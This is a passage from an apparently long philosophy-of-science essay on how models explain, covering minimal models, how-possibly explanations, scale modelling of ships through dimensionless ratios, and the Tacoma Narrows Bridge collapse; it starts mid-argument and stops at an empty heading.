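The justification can come from correcting the idealizations, as McMullin proposed, or from a broader theory that shows when the model is a good approximation. Light rays are an example of the second kind. The calculation of the flagpole's shadow used rays, which do not exist according to wave theory. Reasoning with rays still gives the right shadow for a taller pole or a lower sun. Wave theory shows why rays are a good approximation for objects much larger than the wavelength of light, which is less than a thousandth of a millimetre, and a bad one for a slit about that wide, where the light spreads out.

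Gordon Belot objects to treating such fictions as explanatory. He argues that physicists need only the older theory's mathematics, which they can derive from the newer theory, and don't have to think of it as describing rays. Bokulich replies that the physical picture gives them insight that the mathematics alone does not.

A more serious objection concerns the direction of explanation. Bokulich does not require what-if questions to be about interventions, because she wants her account to cover explanations that cite no causes. Samuel Schindler argues, as do Belot and Lina Jansson, that her account therefore cannot rule out the derivation of a flagpole's height from its shadow as an explanation. Woodward's account can, because an intervention that shortened only the shadow, such as shining a lamp on its end, would not change the pole's height.

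Bokulich regards this as a problem for every account of non-causal explanation and has outlined a solution elsewhere. Povich (2017), in *Model and World*, argues that what-if questions alone cannot supply the direction of explanation, which comes from what depends on what in the world. This is plausible for the flagpole, where everyone already knows what depends on what, but it is less helpful to someone who doesn't know. Where interventions are possible, they remain the best way to find out.

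### Models that leave out nearly everything

Braided rivers split into many shifting channels that separate and rejoin. Bokulich describes two kinds of model that scientists use to study them. Detailed simulations, which include as many processes as a computer can handle, give the best predictions of a river's features, but they are so complicated that they give little insight into why the channels form. To learn why they form, scientists use very simple models, in which water moves between the cells of a grid according to a few rules. These models may predict a particular river badly even if they represent the basic mechanism correctly.

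In a 2014 paper, Batterman and Collin Rice offered an account of how such sparse models explain. One of their examples is a model of a flowing liquid. Particles with no size sit on a hexagonal grid, and at each step every particle moves one place in one of six directions. When particles meet head-on with zero total momentum, their directions turn by 60 degrees. Hardly any of this is true of water, but with thousands of particles and steps, and some averaging, the pattern of movement closely resembles that of a real fluid.

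On their account, the model explains because physicists can use a technique called renormalization to show that the details it gets wrong don't matter. In a grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, physicists replace every block of four with a single magnet that points the way most of the four did. They repeat this until further rounds change nothing. Systems that differ greatly at the start can end in the same state, and the process has then removed the details that distinguished them. The hexagonal model and real fluids are related in this way, and they share three features: particles affect only their near neighbours, the number of particles and their total momentum stay the same, and no direction is special.

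Batterman and Rice deny that sharing these features with water is what makes the model explanatory. They think people must also be able to say why the features are necessary, why the other details are irrelevant, and why such different fluids share the features. Lange replied that the shared features do give the model its explanatory power.

Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, agrees with Lange. He argues that renormalization shows that the details are irrelevant but not why they are. For comparison, the cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but appears to be irrelevant to consciousness, and knowing this does not tell us why. Like Lange, Povich also sees the start of a regress. If the model explains nothing until someone explains why fluids share the three features, it is unclear why that second explanation would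 not need a third.

Liquid crystals support Povich's view. Their particles are often rod-shaped, so some directions in them are special, and the standard equations of fluid flow do not describe them accurately. The flow of water therefore depends on there being no special direction, and the hexagonal model represents this correctly. Renormalization, then, identifies which features matter, and the model explains by representing them. Showing that a detail is irrelevant is still useful, because it shows what would have happened if that detail had been different.

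### How something could happen and how it does

In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling used coins on a checkerboard to study why neighbourhoods become segregated. Two kinds of coin stand for two groups of people. A coin moves if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind, so one with eight neighbours stays if three of them are of its own kind. Even with such mild preferences, the board ends up segregated.

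Schelling showed how segregation could arise without anyone wanting it. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation, as opposed to a how-actually explanation, which identifies what actually produced the thing being explained. William Dray introduced the idea of how-possibly explanations in the 1950s to describe explanations in history that show why an event need not have been surprising. He thought they were complete in themselves and answered a different question from other explanations, but Robert Brandon thinks a how-possibly explanation gradually becomes a how-actually one as evidence for it accumulates.

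Craver adds that a how-actually model must correctly describe the details of the mechanism. Bokulich disagrees, citing the striped vegetation known as tiger bush, which grows in dry regions such as south-west Niger. The stripes appear with many kinds of plant and soil, and several models produce them. The more exactly scientists specify the mechanism, the less sure they are that it is the one at work in Niger. A detailed model is therefore more likely than a general one to remain a how-possibly explanation.

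In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan applies the distinction to neural networks that scientists use to study the world. She argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target system, limits the understanding these networks give. Many people instead blame the fact that nobody can follow how the networks work. Schelling's model is easy to follow, but it could not explain segregation in real cities until researchers had evidence that people's preferences were among the causes. They found only limited evidence of this, many years later.

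She compares three networks that are about equally hard to see into:

- One network identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how the look of a mole relates to cancer, so the link is strong, and the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- A second network, trained on the records of some 700,000 patients, predicts 78 diseases. It did poorly on diabetes without complications, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that the network relies partly on which tests doctors ordered, and not only on signs of disease.
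- A third network guesses whether people are gay or straight from pictures on dating websites. With five pictures of each person, it scored 91 per cent for men and 83 per cent for women at telling which of two people was gay. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but many of the features it used were matters of grooming and of how people pose.

All three networks predict well, so neither accuracy nor opacity accounts for the difference in what people can learn from them. But opacity and the problem of establishing the link are less separate than Sullivan's argument suggests, because the link is harder to establish when a network is harder to see into. For example, a network that appears to distinguish wolves from dogs may be detecting snow in the background. Researchers can discover this by checking which parts of the picture affect the answer, and Sullivan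 accepts that they need some such check.

Sullivan also grants that opacity prevents people from understanding how the network itself works. When the network is the target system, the link that matters is between the network and its simplified description. A short list of rules is easy to follow, but that isn't evidence that the network uses them.

### The conditions compared

None of these proposals sets a level of predictive accuracy at which a model begins to explain. Their supporters broadly share two conditions:

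- The model must give correct answers to questions about what would have happened if something had been different, and not only about what does happen.
- There must be some reason, beyond a match with the observed behaviour, to think that the model represents what the explanandum depends on in this particular target system.

They dispute four others:

- The what-if questions must concern interventions. Woodward requires this, but Bokulich and Povich do not.
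- The model's variables must map onto the parts of a mechanism. Kaplan and Craver require this, and Ross rejects it.
- Scientists must be able to correct the model's false assumptions, or show that they are harmless. McMullin, Elgin and Sober defend versions of this condition, and Batterman and Rice argue that some good explanations violate it.
- Somebody must be able to say why the omitted details don't matter. Batterman and Rice require this of minimal models, while Lange and Povich think it is enough for the model to get the relevant features right.

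## How a scale model predicts its full-size original

A shipbuilder can tow a small model along a tank of water to predict how much force it will take to drive the full-size ship through the sea. The hard part is converting the force measured on the model into the force on the ship. John Scott Russell, a Victorian naval architect, tested many small models and concluded that he could not use them to predict how large ships would behave. Susan Sterrett recounts in *Physically Similar Systems* that William Froude then worked out how to do the conversion. The Admiralty tested his method on a warship, HMS *Greyhound*, and the results agreed with those from his 1:16 model.

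### From equal shapes to equal ratios

Two figures are geometrically similar if they have the same shape, so the ratio between any two lengths in one equals the corresponding ratio in the other. A simple use of this is finding a pole's height from its shadow, because a metre stick and its shadow form a triangle of the same shape as the pole and its shadow.

Objects of the same shape but different sizes can behave differently. Galileo pointed out that a giant with a man's proportions could not stand up. A giant ten times as tall as a man would weigh a thousand times as much, but his leg bones would have only a hundred times the cross-section to carry the weight.

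Even a full-size copy may not behave like the original. In December 2003 a team tried to fly an exact replica of the Wright brothers' aeroplane where the original had flown exactly a hundred years earlier. The replica, built with the same materials and some period tools, never left the ground. The team blamed engine trouble and a lack of wind, and said they had accurately reproduced one of the Wrights' failed attempts in 1904. In *Models of machines and models of phenomena*, Sterrett concludes from cases like this that things are similar only with respect to some behaviour.

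Engineers therefore aim for physical similarity. Two systems are physically similar with respect to a behaviour if the dimensionless ratios that determine it have the same values in both. The units in a dimensionless ratio cancel, so its value is the same in metres as in feet. The two systems can still differ in size, speed, forces and materials. To model an ocean cable, for example, engineers used plastic pipe because it had the right stiffness at the smaller scale, and added powdered lead to make it dense enough. Sterrett's *Scale Modeling* describes this as typical of the care such models need.

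Equal ratios let people convert measurements from one system to the other. In one of Galileo's dialogues, a character wants to know the length of a string that hangs from a point too high to see. He ties a weight to it and sets it swinging. While a friend counts 20 of its swings, he counts 240 swings of a string one braccio (roughly an arm's length) long. The length multiplied by the square of the number of swings in a given time is the same for every pendulum, so he can calculate, without knowing how long they counted, that the long string measures $(240/20)^2 = 144$ braccia.

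### The pi theorem

An engineer who has an equation for some behaviour can find the relevant ratios by rearranging it. Without an equation, the engineer can use the pi theorem, which starts from a complete list of the quantities involved. According to the theorem, any relation between these quantities can be rewritten as a relation between dimensionless products of them. The number of products is usually the number of quantities minus the number of basic units, such as the metre, kilogram and second, needed to measure them. The theorem follows from the requirement that all terms in a physical equation have the same dimensions, since a length can't be added to a time.

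Suppose that the time $T$ of a pendulum's small swings might depend on its length $l$, its mass $m$ and the strength of gravity $g$. That makes four quantities and three basic units, so there is one dimensionless product:

$$\Pi = \frac{gT^2}{l}$$

Gravity is in metres per second squared, so multiplying it by the period squared gives metres, the same unit as the length on the bottom of the fraction. The mass cannot appear, because nothing else on the list contains kilograms to cancel it. There is no other dimensionless product for $\Pi$ to vary with, so it has the same value for every pendulum, and one measurement is enough to find it.

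This is why the one-metre pendulum has a period of two seconds on Earth but almost five on the Moon. Gravity there is about a sixth as strong, so $T^2$ must be about six times as large. We can predict this without solving the pendulum's equation of motion.

With several products, the theorem establishes only that one of them is some function of the others, without identifying the function. A scale model lets an engineer make a prediction without knowing the function. If the engineer gives all the other products the same values in the model as in the original, the function must have the same value in both, and the engineer can measure that value on the model.

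The theorem is usually named after Edgar Buckingham, an American physicist who published it in 1914. Sterrett notes that others had already proved versions of it, including Vaschy in 1892 and Riabouchinsky in 1911. She thinks Buckingham's real contribution was a clear, general definition of physically similar systems.

### A ship and its model

For example, a ship 100 metres long that will travel at 10 metres per second might have a model 4 metres long, a scale of 1:25. Most of the drag on a ship comes from the waves it makes and the friction of water against its hull.

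Gravity pulls the raised water in a wave back down, so the ratio that matters for waves compares the ship's motion with the effect of gravity. It is called the Froude number:

$$Fr = \frac{V}{\sqrt{gL}}$$

Here $V$ is the speed and $L$ the length. The ship's Froude number is $10/\sqrt{9.81 \times 100}$, or about 0.32. For the model to have the same one, its speed must be

$$V_{\text{model}} = 10 \times \sqrt{\frac{4}{100}} = 2 \text{ metres per second}$$

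At that speed the model makes the same pattern of waves as the ship, but 25 times smaller.

The wave-making force $F$ appears in another dimensionless product, $F/(\rho V^2 L^2)$, where $\rho$ is the density of the water. If this force depends only on density, speed, length and gravity, then the product is the same for a ship and a model with equal Froude numbers. The ship is 5 times as fast as the model and 25 times as long, so in water of the same density the force on it is $5^2 \times 25^2 = 15{,}625$ times as large, which is 25 cubed. A wave-making force of 10 newtons on the model becomes 156,250 newtons on the ship.

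Friction depends on a different ratio, the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity, or internal friction:

$$Re = \frac{VL}{\nu}$$

The symbol $\nu$ stands for the viscosity divided by the density, which for water is about a millionth of a square metre per second. The ship's Reynolds number is therefore about a billion. At 2 metres per second the model's is about 8 million, which is 125 times too small. To match the ship's in the same water, the model would have to travel at

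$$V_{\text{model}} = 10 \times \frac{100}{4} = 250 \text{ metres per second}$$

This is about as fast as an airliner, and it would make the Froude number 125 times too large.

Changing the fluid doesn't help, because matching both numbers would require a fluid with 1/125 of water's $\nu$. Wassgren (2016), in *Modeling and Similarity*, does the same calculation for a 1:100 model, which would need a fluid with 1/1000 of water's $\nu$, and notes that no common fluid has a $\nu$ close to that.

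### Correcting for friction

Engineers settle for partial similarity, in which they match some of the relevant ratios and correct for the others. For a ship they match the Froude number and work out the friction separately. With invented figures for the drag, the procedure that Wassgren describes goes like this:

1. Tow the model at 2 metres per second and measure the total drag, say 30 newtons.
2. Calculate the friction on the model, say 18 newtons.
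3. Subtract it, which leaves 12 newtons for the waves.
4. Multiply by 15,625 to get the wave-making force on the ship, 187,500 newtons.
5. Calculate the friction on the ship, say 135,000 newtons.
6. Add the two to get a total of 322,500 newtons.

Multiplying the whole 30 newtons by 15,625 would have given 468,750 newtons, which is about 45 per cent too high.

Scientific American's 1907 article *Simple Explanation of Model Basin Methods* works through a real test at the same scale. At 4 knots, a 20-foot model had 7.73 pounds of drag left after the subtraction. This scales up to about 120,800 pounds for a 500-foot ship at 20 knots in fresh water. Seawater is 2.6 per cent denser, which raises the figure to about 123,900 pounds.

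The friction estimates came from experiments in which Froude and others towed flat boards. Scientific American warned that the boards were much shorter and smoother than a ship's bottom, and that the experimenters had towed them slowly. Any friction that the calculation misses on the model stays in the remainder, which the engineers multiply by 15,625. Even so, the method can work well. In an example from Wassgren, a 1:80 model of the US Navy frigate *Oliver Hazard Perry* predicted the ship's total drag to within about 5 per cent.

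The same is true of other scale models. Sterrett explains that engineers generally cannot match all the relevant ratios of forces unless the model is full-size, because there are too many ratios and too few quantities to adjust. With rivers, they deliberately make the model deeper, relative to its width, than the real river. If they scaled the depth down as much as the width, the water would be so shallow that the river bed would affect it far too much.

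Even when only one ratio has to match, matching it can be hard. A submarine deep under water makes no waves, so its designers can concentrate on the Reynolds number. In *Dynamic similarity, the dimensionless science*, Bolster, Hershberger and Donnelly (2011) consider a 110-metre submarine moving at about 10 metres per second. A 6-metre model towed at half that speed reaches only about 1/36 of the submarine's Reynolds number. Blowing air over the model at half the speed of sound still isn't enough. Engineers at a NASA wind tunnel came close to the required value by using very cold air under pressure, which is denser and less viscous.

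Experiments at very different scales can agree closely when they match the one ratio that matters, which for flow through a pipe is the Reynolds number. Researchers at Princeton measured friction in a 34-metre pipe filled with compressed air, using an apparatus that weighed about 25 tons. A group at the University of Oregon used a 28-centimetre tube that weighed about an ounce, and filled it with various gases and with liquid helium. Bolster and colleagues report that the two sets of results agreed to within about 2 per cent where their Reynolds numbers overlapped.

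### What Sterrett thinks philosophers get wrong

Sterrett (2009), in *Similarity and Dimensional Analysis*, argues that physical similarity is a matter of proportion. A ship and its model differ in length, speed and drag, but they have the same Froude number. Sterrett is replying to a common view among philosophers that similarity means sharing a feature, such as being the same shade of red. Ronald Giere wrote that "anything is similar to anything else in countless respects", and Nelson Goodman thought the notion too loose for philosophy. If they are right, calling a model similar to a ship is little more than picking out convenient features.

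She also complains that philosophers confuse scale modelling with geometric resemblance. Textbooks correctly describe scale modelling as a generalisation of geometric similarity, but philosophers have misread this to mean that it is another kind of geometric similarity.

Part of Goodman's worry remains, because someone still has to choose the respect in which two things should be similar. The towed model resembles the ship in its waves but not in its friction. But once engineers have chosen the behaviour and the ratios that determine it, they can measure whether the two are similar.

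Sterrett's other complaint is that many philosophers assume computers have made scale models obsolete. The US Army's engineers built a 40-acre model of the Mississippi basin that reproduced a day's events in a few minutes, and used it to make predictions during the Missouri River flood of 1952. In the 1970s a computer program replaced it, but engineers had first run experiments on the model to produce data for the program. Louisiana State University has since built a new physical model of the lower river. A scale model also requires less knowledge because it can work without the equations a simulation needs to describe the behaviour, an advantage Sterrett thinks philosophers overlook.

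### Predicting without knowing why

Engineers do need to know which quantities matter, and they have to decide this before the test. Buckingham told the physicist Lord Rayleigh in a letter that "Physics came in only at the start", in the choice of variables, and that everything after that was logic. The logic cannot show whether the list of variables is complete. If an engineer leaves viscosity off the list for a ship, the theorem still yields two valid products, the Froude number and one containing the drag. The engineer would then multiply the whole drag by 15,625 and get the answer that was 45 per cent too high.

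It isn't always obvious which quantities belong on the list. In 1914 many aeronautical researchers doubted that viscosity mattered in air, which has very little of it. Rayleigh tried to settle the more general question of whether viscosity affects flow by sending a fluid through a narrowed tube and varying its temperature, which changed its viscosity. This intervention gave him evidence of what the flow depends on. The right list can also change with size. Surface tension hardly affects a large ship, but it can affect a small enough model.

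Predicting successfully from a scale model therefore requires some causal knowledge. The modeller has to know what the behaviour depends on but, as in the drug trial, not how those factors produce it.

Bolster and colleagues give an example in which two rival theories even lead to the same scaling rule. Light bends as it passes a star. If the angle depends only on the star's mass $m$, the distance $r$ at which the light passes, the speed of light $c$ and the gravitational constant $G$, then for small angles dimensional reasoning suggests

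$$\theta = \alpha\,\frac{Gm}{rc^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is an unknown number. Newton's physics gives 2 for this number and general relativity gives 4, which agrees with the best measurements to within 0.02 per cent. But an astronomer who had measured the bending near the sun could predict that a star of the same size and twice the mass would bend light twice as much, without having heard of either theory.

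As a model ship is towed faster through a tank, its drag rises unevenly, with humps at some speeds and hollows at others. A shipbuilder can convert this curve to full scale and correctly predict the speeds at which the ship will have unusually high drag, without knowing why. According to Scientific American, the humps occur at speeds where the waves from the bow reinforce those from the stern, and the hollows where they partly cancel them. The drag readings alone do not reveal this, but the waves are visible in the tank. Pincock's *Concrete Scale Models, Essential Idealization, and Causal Explanation* defends using some scale models to explain as well as predict. It argues that models of the waves that landslides cause, for example, can reliably support causal explanations even though some of their idealizations are essential to them.

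## Using a scale model to find out why a design is unstable

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge across a sea channel in Washington State, opened on 1 July 1940 and fell on 7 November in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Engineers were already testing models of it in a wind tunnel to predict how the bridge would move, find out why it moved, and choose a repair. The prediction came true within days, but people argued about the cause for decades.

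### The bounce and the two models

The bridge was unusually slender. Its central span was 2,800 feet long and 39 feet wide, a ratio of 72 to 1. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* compares it with three other suspension bridges, whose ratios were between 31 and 47 to 1. The bridge also had solid steel girders, 8 feet deep, where other bridges had an open lattice of steel called a truss. The Engineer's *This week in 1941 failure of the Tacoma Narrows bridge* explains that wind could not blow through these girders and had to pass above and below them.

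In May 1940, while workmen were still finishing the deck, people noticed waves running along it. The engineers fitted four hydraulic jacks as shock absorbers, but the jacks made no noticeable difference. In October they tied the side spans down with cables. According to WSDOT, this reduced the bounce in the side spans but not in the central one.

Meanwhile the state's Toll Bridge Authority had hired F. Bert Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, to find a remedy. He and his students built a 1:200 model of the whole bridge and a 1:20 model of a piece of its deck. The model of the whole bridge could show waves travelling along the span, but its girders were only about half an inch deep, which made them harder to alter than the section model's girders, which were nearly five inches deep. The section model represented only 160 feet of deck, without the towers and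 main cables.

### Copying the motion and finding its cause

Under certain conditions, Farquharson saw the model twist, with one edge of the deck rising as the other fell. The real bridge had so far only moved up and down. He later told reporters that he and his colleagues had said "it would be the end of the bridge" if the real one ever twisted like that.

This was a good prediction, but it didn't show the cause. The model had the same narrow deck, solid girders and flexibility as the bridge, so someone who blamed any one of these would have expected the model to twist.

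To choose between these possible causes, an engineer has to change one and leave the others alone. Farquharson reported that the solid girders probably caused the instability, and proposed two remedies. The state could cut holes in the girders to let the wind through, or cover them with curved steel plates, called fairings, to deflect it. Neither remedy changes the width of the deck, so if either one steadies a model, the model's motion must depend on more than the deck's narrowness.

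But holes make a girder lighter as well as changing the path of the wind. A November 1946 photograph in the University of Washington Libraries' *University of Washington Engineering Experiment Station collection of Tacoma Narrows Bridge photographs* shows a section model of the original bridge, mounted on springs, with tape over the holes in its girder. Tape blocks the wind without putting the metal back, so tests with and without the tape would differ in almost nothing but the path of the wind.

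Such a test is the kind of intervention that Woodward's condition concerns. It can show that the motion depends on how the girders block the wind, but it can't show how the blocked wind moves the deck.

Choosing a repair is a separate task, because a change that fixes one problem may cause another. On 6 November, Farquharson and Clark Eldridge, one of the bridge's engineers, agreed to fit wind deflectors, starting on the south side of the central span. They expected to install enough within 10 days to steady the bridge against a south wind, and to finish both sides within 45 days.

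### The collapse and the inquiry

The next morning the wind rose from 38 to 42 miles per hour, and the deck went up and down 38 times a minute. Shortly after ten it began to twist instead, 12 times a minute, and within minutes the road was tilting up to 45 degrees each way. At one point the wind dropped for a while and the span steadied. Just after eleven, a 600-foot piece of roadway fell into the water, and most of the rest of the central span soon followed.

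Farquharson timed the bridge's motion with a stopwatch while he was on it. His timing is useful because many people have since watched the collapse at the wrong speed. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, found that technicians had converted the film to video as though the camera had run at 24 frames a second, when it had run at 16. On the videos the deck twists 18 times a minute instead of the actual 12.

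The federal government appointed three engineers, Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, to investigate, and they delivered *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (1941) the following March. *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, an article in the engineering magazine STRUCTURE, reprints their conclusions. They found that the designers had allowed properly for steady forces, but that the bridge was extraordinarily flexible and could absorb little energy from moving ones. They thought that turbulent wind had probably caused the bounce, and that the twisting had probably started because a metal band holding the deck's central ties to the north cable had slipped. Once the deck had begun to twist in a high wind, the twist tended to grow.

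Their conclusions separate the question of why the bridge twisted that morning, when it had not twisted before, from the question of why the twist grew until the deck broke. According to WSDOT, the bridge had stood steady that autumn in winds of more than 50 miles per hour, so a strong wind was not enough to make it twist, unless those earlier winds blew along the bridge rather than across it. The slipped band is a plausible answer to the first question but not to the second.

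The inquiry's three engineers also doubted the repair. They found the evidence inconclusive on whether fairings would have reduced the bounce, and had some evidence that fairings would have made the bridge less stable against twisting. If they were right, Farquharson could have correctly blamed the girders and still chosen a repair that would have made twisting, the more dangerous motion, worse.

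### Gusts and regular vortices

Random gusts could have shaken the deck, but they don't readily explain a steady motion that keeps growing. They can set a flexible structure swinging at its natural rate, but they are as likely to oppose the swing as to reinforce it. WSDOT summarises the inquiry's verdict on the whole failure as "random action of turbulent wind", although in their conclusions the engineers blamed turbulence only for the bounce.

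A better-known answer is resonance. When wind blows past a blunt object, swirls of air called vortices break away from alternate sides. They leave a pattern called a Kármán vortex street, after the von Karman who served on the inquiry. Each vortex gives the object a small push. If the pushes come at the rate at which the object naturally moves, the motion builds up, as it does when someone pushes a child's swing in time. Olson and colleagues found this explanation in a *New York Times* article from two days after the collapse, and it later appeared in widely used physics textbooks.

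In 1991, K. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan published a paper against it in the *American Journal of Physics*. One of their arguments was a simple check of whether the pushes would have come at the right rate. The rate $f$ at which vortices break away is

$$f = St \times \frac{U}{D}$$

where $U$ is the wind speed, $D$ is the depth of the object facing the wind, and $St$ is the Strouhal number, a dimensionless ratio that depends on the object's shape. STRUCTURE (2018) gives 0.11 for this deck. A wind of 42 miles per hour is 61.6 feet per second, and the girders were 8 feet deep, so

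$$f = 0.11 \times \frac{61.6}{8} \approx 0.85 \text{ per second}$$

Writers on the collapse usually round this up to about 1 hertz, or once per second. The deck twisted 12 times a minute, which is 0.2 hertz, so the vortices would have pushed it about four times in each twist, and the pushes would largely have cancelled out. Even in the speeded-up videos, the deck twists at 0.3 hertz, which is far too slow to match the vortices. A wind of only about 10 miles per hour would have produced vortices at 0.2 hertz.

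The same check gives more support to resonance as an explanation of the bounce. The deck bounced 38 times a minute, or 0.63 hertz, which was much closer to the rate of the vortices. A moving deck can also make vortices form at the rate of its own motion, which engineers call lock-in. STRUCTURE reports that people now believe lock-in caused the everyday bounce. It adds that vibrations of this kind limit themselves as they grow, which would explain why the bridge could bounce for four months without breaking. Regular vortices may therefore explain the bounce, though not the twisting.

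### A twist that feeds itself

Billah and Scanlan argued that the twist was flutter, in which an object's own movement makes the wind push it further. Ordinarily air and friction resist a movement and make it die away, which is called damping. In flutter the air does the opposite, so engineers speak of negative damping. Notes based on their paper from MIT OpenCourseWare put the idea into an equation. With $\theta$ for the angle of the deck, and dots for its speed and acceleration,

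$$\ddot\theta + (b - a)\,\dot\theta + \omega^2\theta = 0$$

Here $b$ is the damping from the structure, $a$ is the wind's contribution, which depends on its speed, and $\omega$ sets how fast the deck naturally twists. In a light wind, $b$ is larger than $a$ and any twist dies away. When the wind is strong enough to make $a$ larger than $b$, the size of the twist grows as $e^{kt}$, where $k = (a-b)/2$. For illustration, if $k$ were 0.01 per second, a twist of 1 degree would double about every 70 seconds and pass 45 degrees in a little over six minutes. The deck twists at roughly its natural rate throughout, so the growth doesn't require an outside force with a matching rhythm.

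The two accounts also differ on how the motion should change as the wind rises. Resonance should be strongest at one wind speed and weaker above it, whereas flutter should start at a critical speed and get stronger above it. Olson and colleagues cite a 2003 article by Bernard Feldman, who found no resonance peak for the twisting motion.

An engineer can test for flutter directly by twisting a section model in a wind tunnel and measuring whether the air damps the twisting or amplifies it. A professor named Dunn made such measurements at the California Institute of Technology for the 1941 inquiry. Scanlan (2002), in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, calls them a key part of the inquiry's report and suggests that the matter stayed confused afterwards because too few people had read the report.

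The result of a section test converts to full scale through a dimensionless ratio, as physical similarity requires. The ratio is the wind speed divided by the product of the twisting rate $f$ and the width $B$ of the deck. The inquiry's tests on an H-shaped section put its critical value at 4. If a 1:20 section, just under 2 feet wide, twists on its springs twice a second, it should therefore begin to flutter at about 11 miles per hour. For the bridge the calculation is

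$$U = 4fB = 4 \times 0.2 \times 39 \approx 31 \text{ feet per second}$$

or about 21 miles per hour, which is half the wind speed on the day of the collapse.

*Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports a computer simulation of the bridge and the air around it. The simulation began with a motionless deck in a perfectly steady wind. The deck first bounced in step with the vortices, then twisted more and more violently, so neither motion requires gusts. The paper describes cables, hangers, towers and a deck, but mentions no central ties. This fits the idea that the ties had kept the real deck from twisting until the band slipped.

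Vortices still form when the simulated deck twists, but their timing now follows the deck's motion. A large vortex forms at the windward edge and travels across the deck, and its low pressure pulls on each part it passes. Allan Larsen worked out in 2000 that above the critical speed these pulls add more energy to the twist than they take away. A photograph of vortices around a twisting deck would therefore fit either account. To distinguish them, an engineer has to find out whether the vortices or the deck's motion controls the timing.

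Song and colleagues also used the simulation to test a rival account that leaves out the wind almost entirely. Gianni Arioli and Filippo Gazzola had argued that when a suspension bridge bounces hard enough, the cables and deck pass the energy of the bounce into a twist. They put the threshold for one kind of bounce at 82 million joules. In the simulation, with wind, the twist was already taking over when the bounce had only about one per cent of that energy. Song and colleagues then made changes that nobody could make to a real bridge:

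- They turned off the wind partway through the bounce, and the twist stopped growing.
- They kept the deck from moving up and down at all, and the twist grew almost as fast as before.
- They lowered the wind speed, and the twist grew at 9 metres per second (20 miles per hour) but not at 8.

This is strong evidence that the twist depended on the wind and not on the bounce. The simulation leaves out the structure's own damping, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the growth. But the real span also steadied when the wind dropped, and the simulation's critical speed is close to the one from the 1941 section tests.

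The remaining disagreement is partly about words. Internet Scout quotes Billah and Scanlan as allowing that the term resonance could still apply if the regular pushes came from the bridge's own motion. After more wind-tunnel tests, Farquharson wrote of an "intense resonant oscillation". He had watched the twist on both the model and the bridge and timed it with a stopwatch, but he could not tell from these observations which mechanism was at work.

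### Explaining with a model that is wrong

This evidence would be weak if air flowed differently over the models than over the real bridge, and at first sight it does. To match the real bridge's Reynolds number in ordinary air, the engineers would have had to blow air over the 1:20 section at 20 times the real wind speed, or 840 miles per hour, which is faster than sound. In practice, the Reynolds number of a small bridge model can be too low by a factor of a thousand or more.

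The models of landslide waves that Pincock defends also have faults of this kind. He argues that a model may get one feature wrong and still correctly represent some of the causes of another, even if the first feature affects the second. Modellers support such a claim with experiments. They sort the statements a model implies into types and endorse only some of them. Pincock argues that the endorsed statements are enough for limited forms of causal explanation.

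Models of the bridge are used to explain its twisting even though they have the wrong Reynolds number. The usual defence of this is that the deck had sharp edges. Air flowing round a smooth cylinder may break away at different points depending on the Reynolds number, but air flowing over a sharp edge breaks away there regardless. Song and colleagues use this argument to justify simulating the bridge at a Reynolds number of 10,000, when the real value was about 3 million. They add that the forces on such a deck come mostly from air pressure and very little from friction.

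Scanlan, who did as much as anyone to establish the flutter account, called this defence a "mostly unverified assumption". He warned that air can separate and reattach around extremely small models in ways that it does not at full size. Later successes don't settle the matter. Methods based on section tests have predicted the movements of a 1:100 model of Japan's Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge to well within 10 per cent, but that compares a calculation with another small model. The simulated Tacoma bridge twisted at about the right rate, but that rate depends largely on the structure's stiffness and weight, so it is weak evidence that the simulated air behaved correctly.

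Pincock's advice to sort the claims applies here. The section tests support the claim that a blunt deck of this shape gains energy from a strong enough wind if it is free to twist. The real bridge's behavior is consistent with this, since it twisted violently at about twice the critical speed. It is less certain that a small model can give the exact speed at which a whole bridge starts to flutter. Song and colleagues report that the 1941 inquiry also tested a 1:234 model of the entire bridge and failed to get a reasonable critical speed from it. That model represented far more of the bridge than the section model did, but it was less useful for finding the cause of the twist.

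### What to build instead

Kristian González Barman and Dingmar van Eck hold that a good explanation of a failure also shows how to redesign the thing that failed. The rival explanations of the twist lead to opposite conclusions about whether to stiffen the deck. Suppose engineers had stiffened it so that it twisted at 0.85 hertz instead of 0.2, without changing its width or shape. If regular vortices caused the twist, this would have been a mistake, because a wind of 42 miles per hour would then have pushed the deck at exactly its natural rate. If flutter caused the twist, stiffening would have raised the critical wind speed from 21 to about 90 miles per hour, and the deck would have survived.

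The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, should be more stable than the first under nearly any account of why the first was unstable. It has open trusses 33 feet deep, a wider deck, and grates in the road that let the wind through. Farquharson tested models of it, including one at 1:50, before construction began. The design was sensible, but it changed so many things at once that nobody could tell from its success which of them had mattered. Eldridge's first plan for the 1940 bridge had a truss 25 feet deep, and WSDOT reports that leading bridge engineers who have studied the plan think a bridge built to it would still be standing.

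The case also shows a weakness in judging explanations by how useful they are for redesign. Engineers successfully replaced the bridge more than forty years before Billah and Scanlan's paper, while Farquharson was still describing the failure as resonance. They succeeded because they knew several of the factors that the motion depended on and had enough steel to allow a wide margin on each.

The three engineers of the 1941 inquiry wrote that people already knew enough to design a safe suspension bridge, and that further research should make it possible to design a cheaper one. The Golden Gate Bridge shows what more exact knowledge can add. In the 1950s Farquharson and a colleague found that a section model of this bridge was also strongly unstable in twisting. Its owners added a horizontal truss in about 1955, which in Scanlan's judgement left the bridge only marginally stable. In the early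 1990s Scanlan and another engineer used wind-tunnel models and calculations to show that certain fairings on the deck and railings could substantially raise the wind speed at which the bridge would flutter. Farquharson had also chosen fairings for Tacoma, but the inquiry suspected that they would have made the twisting worse there.

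## Predicting a neural network's outputs from a simpler description

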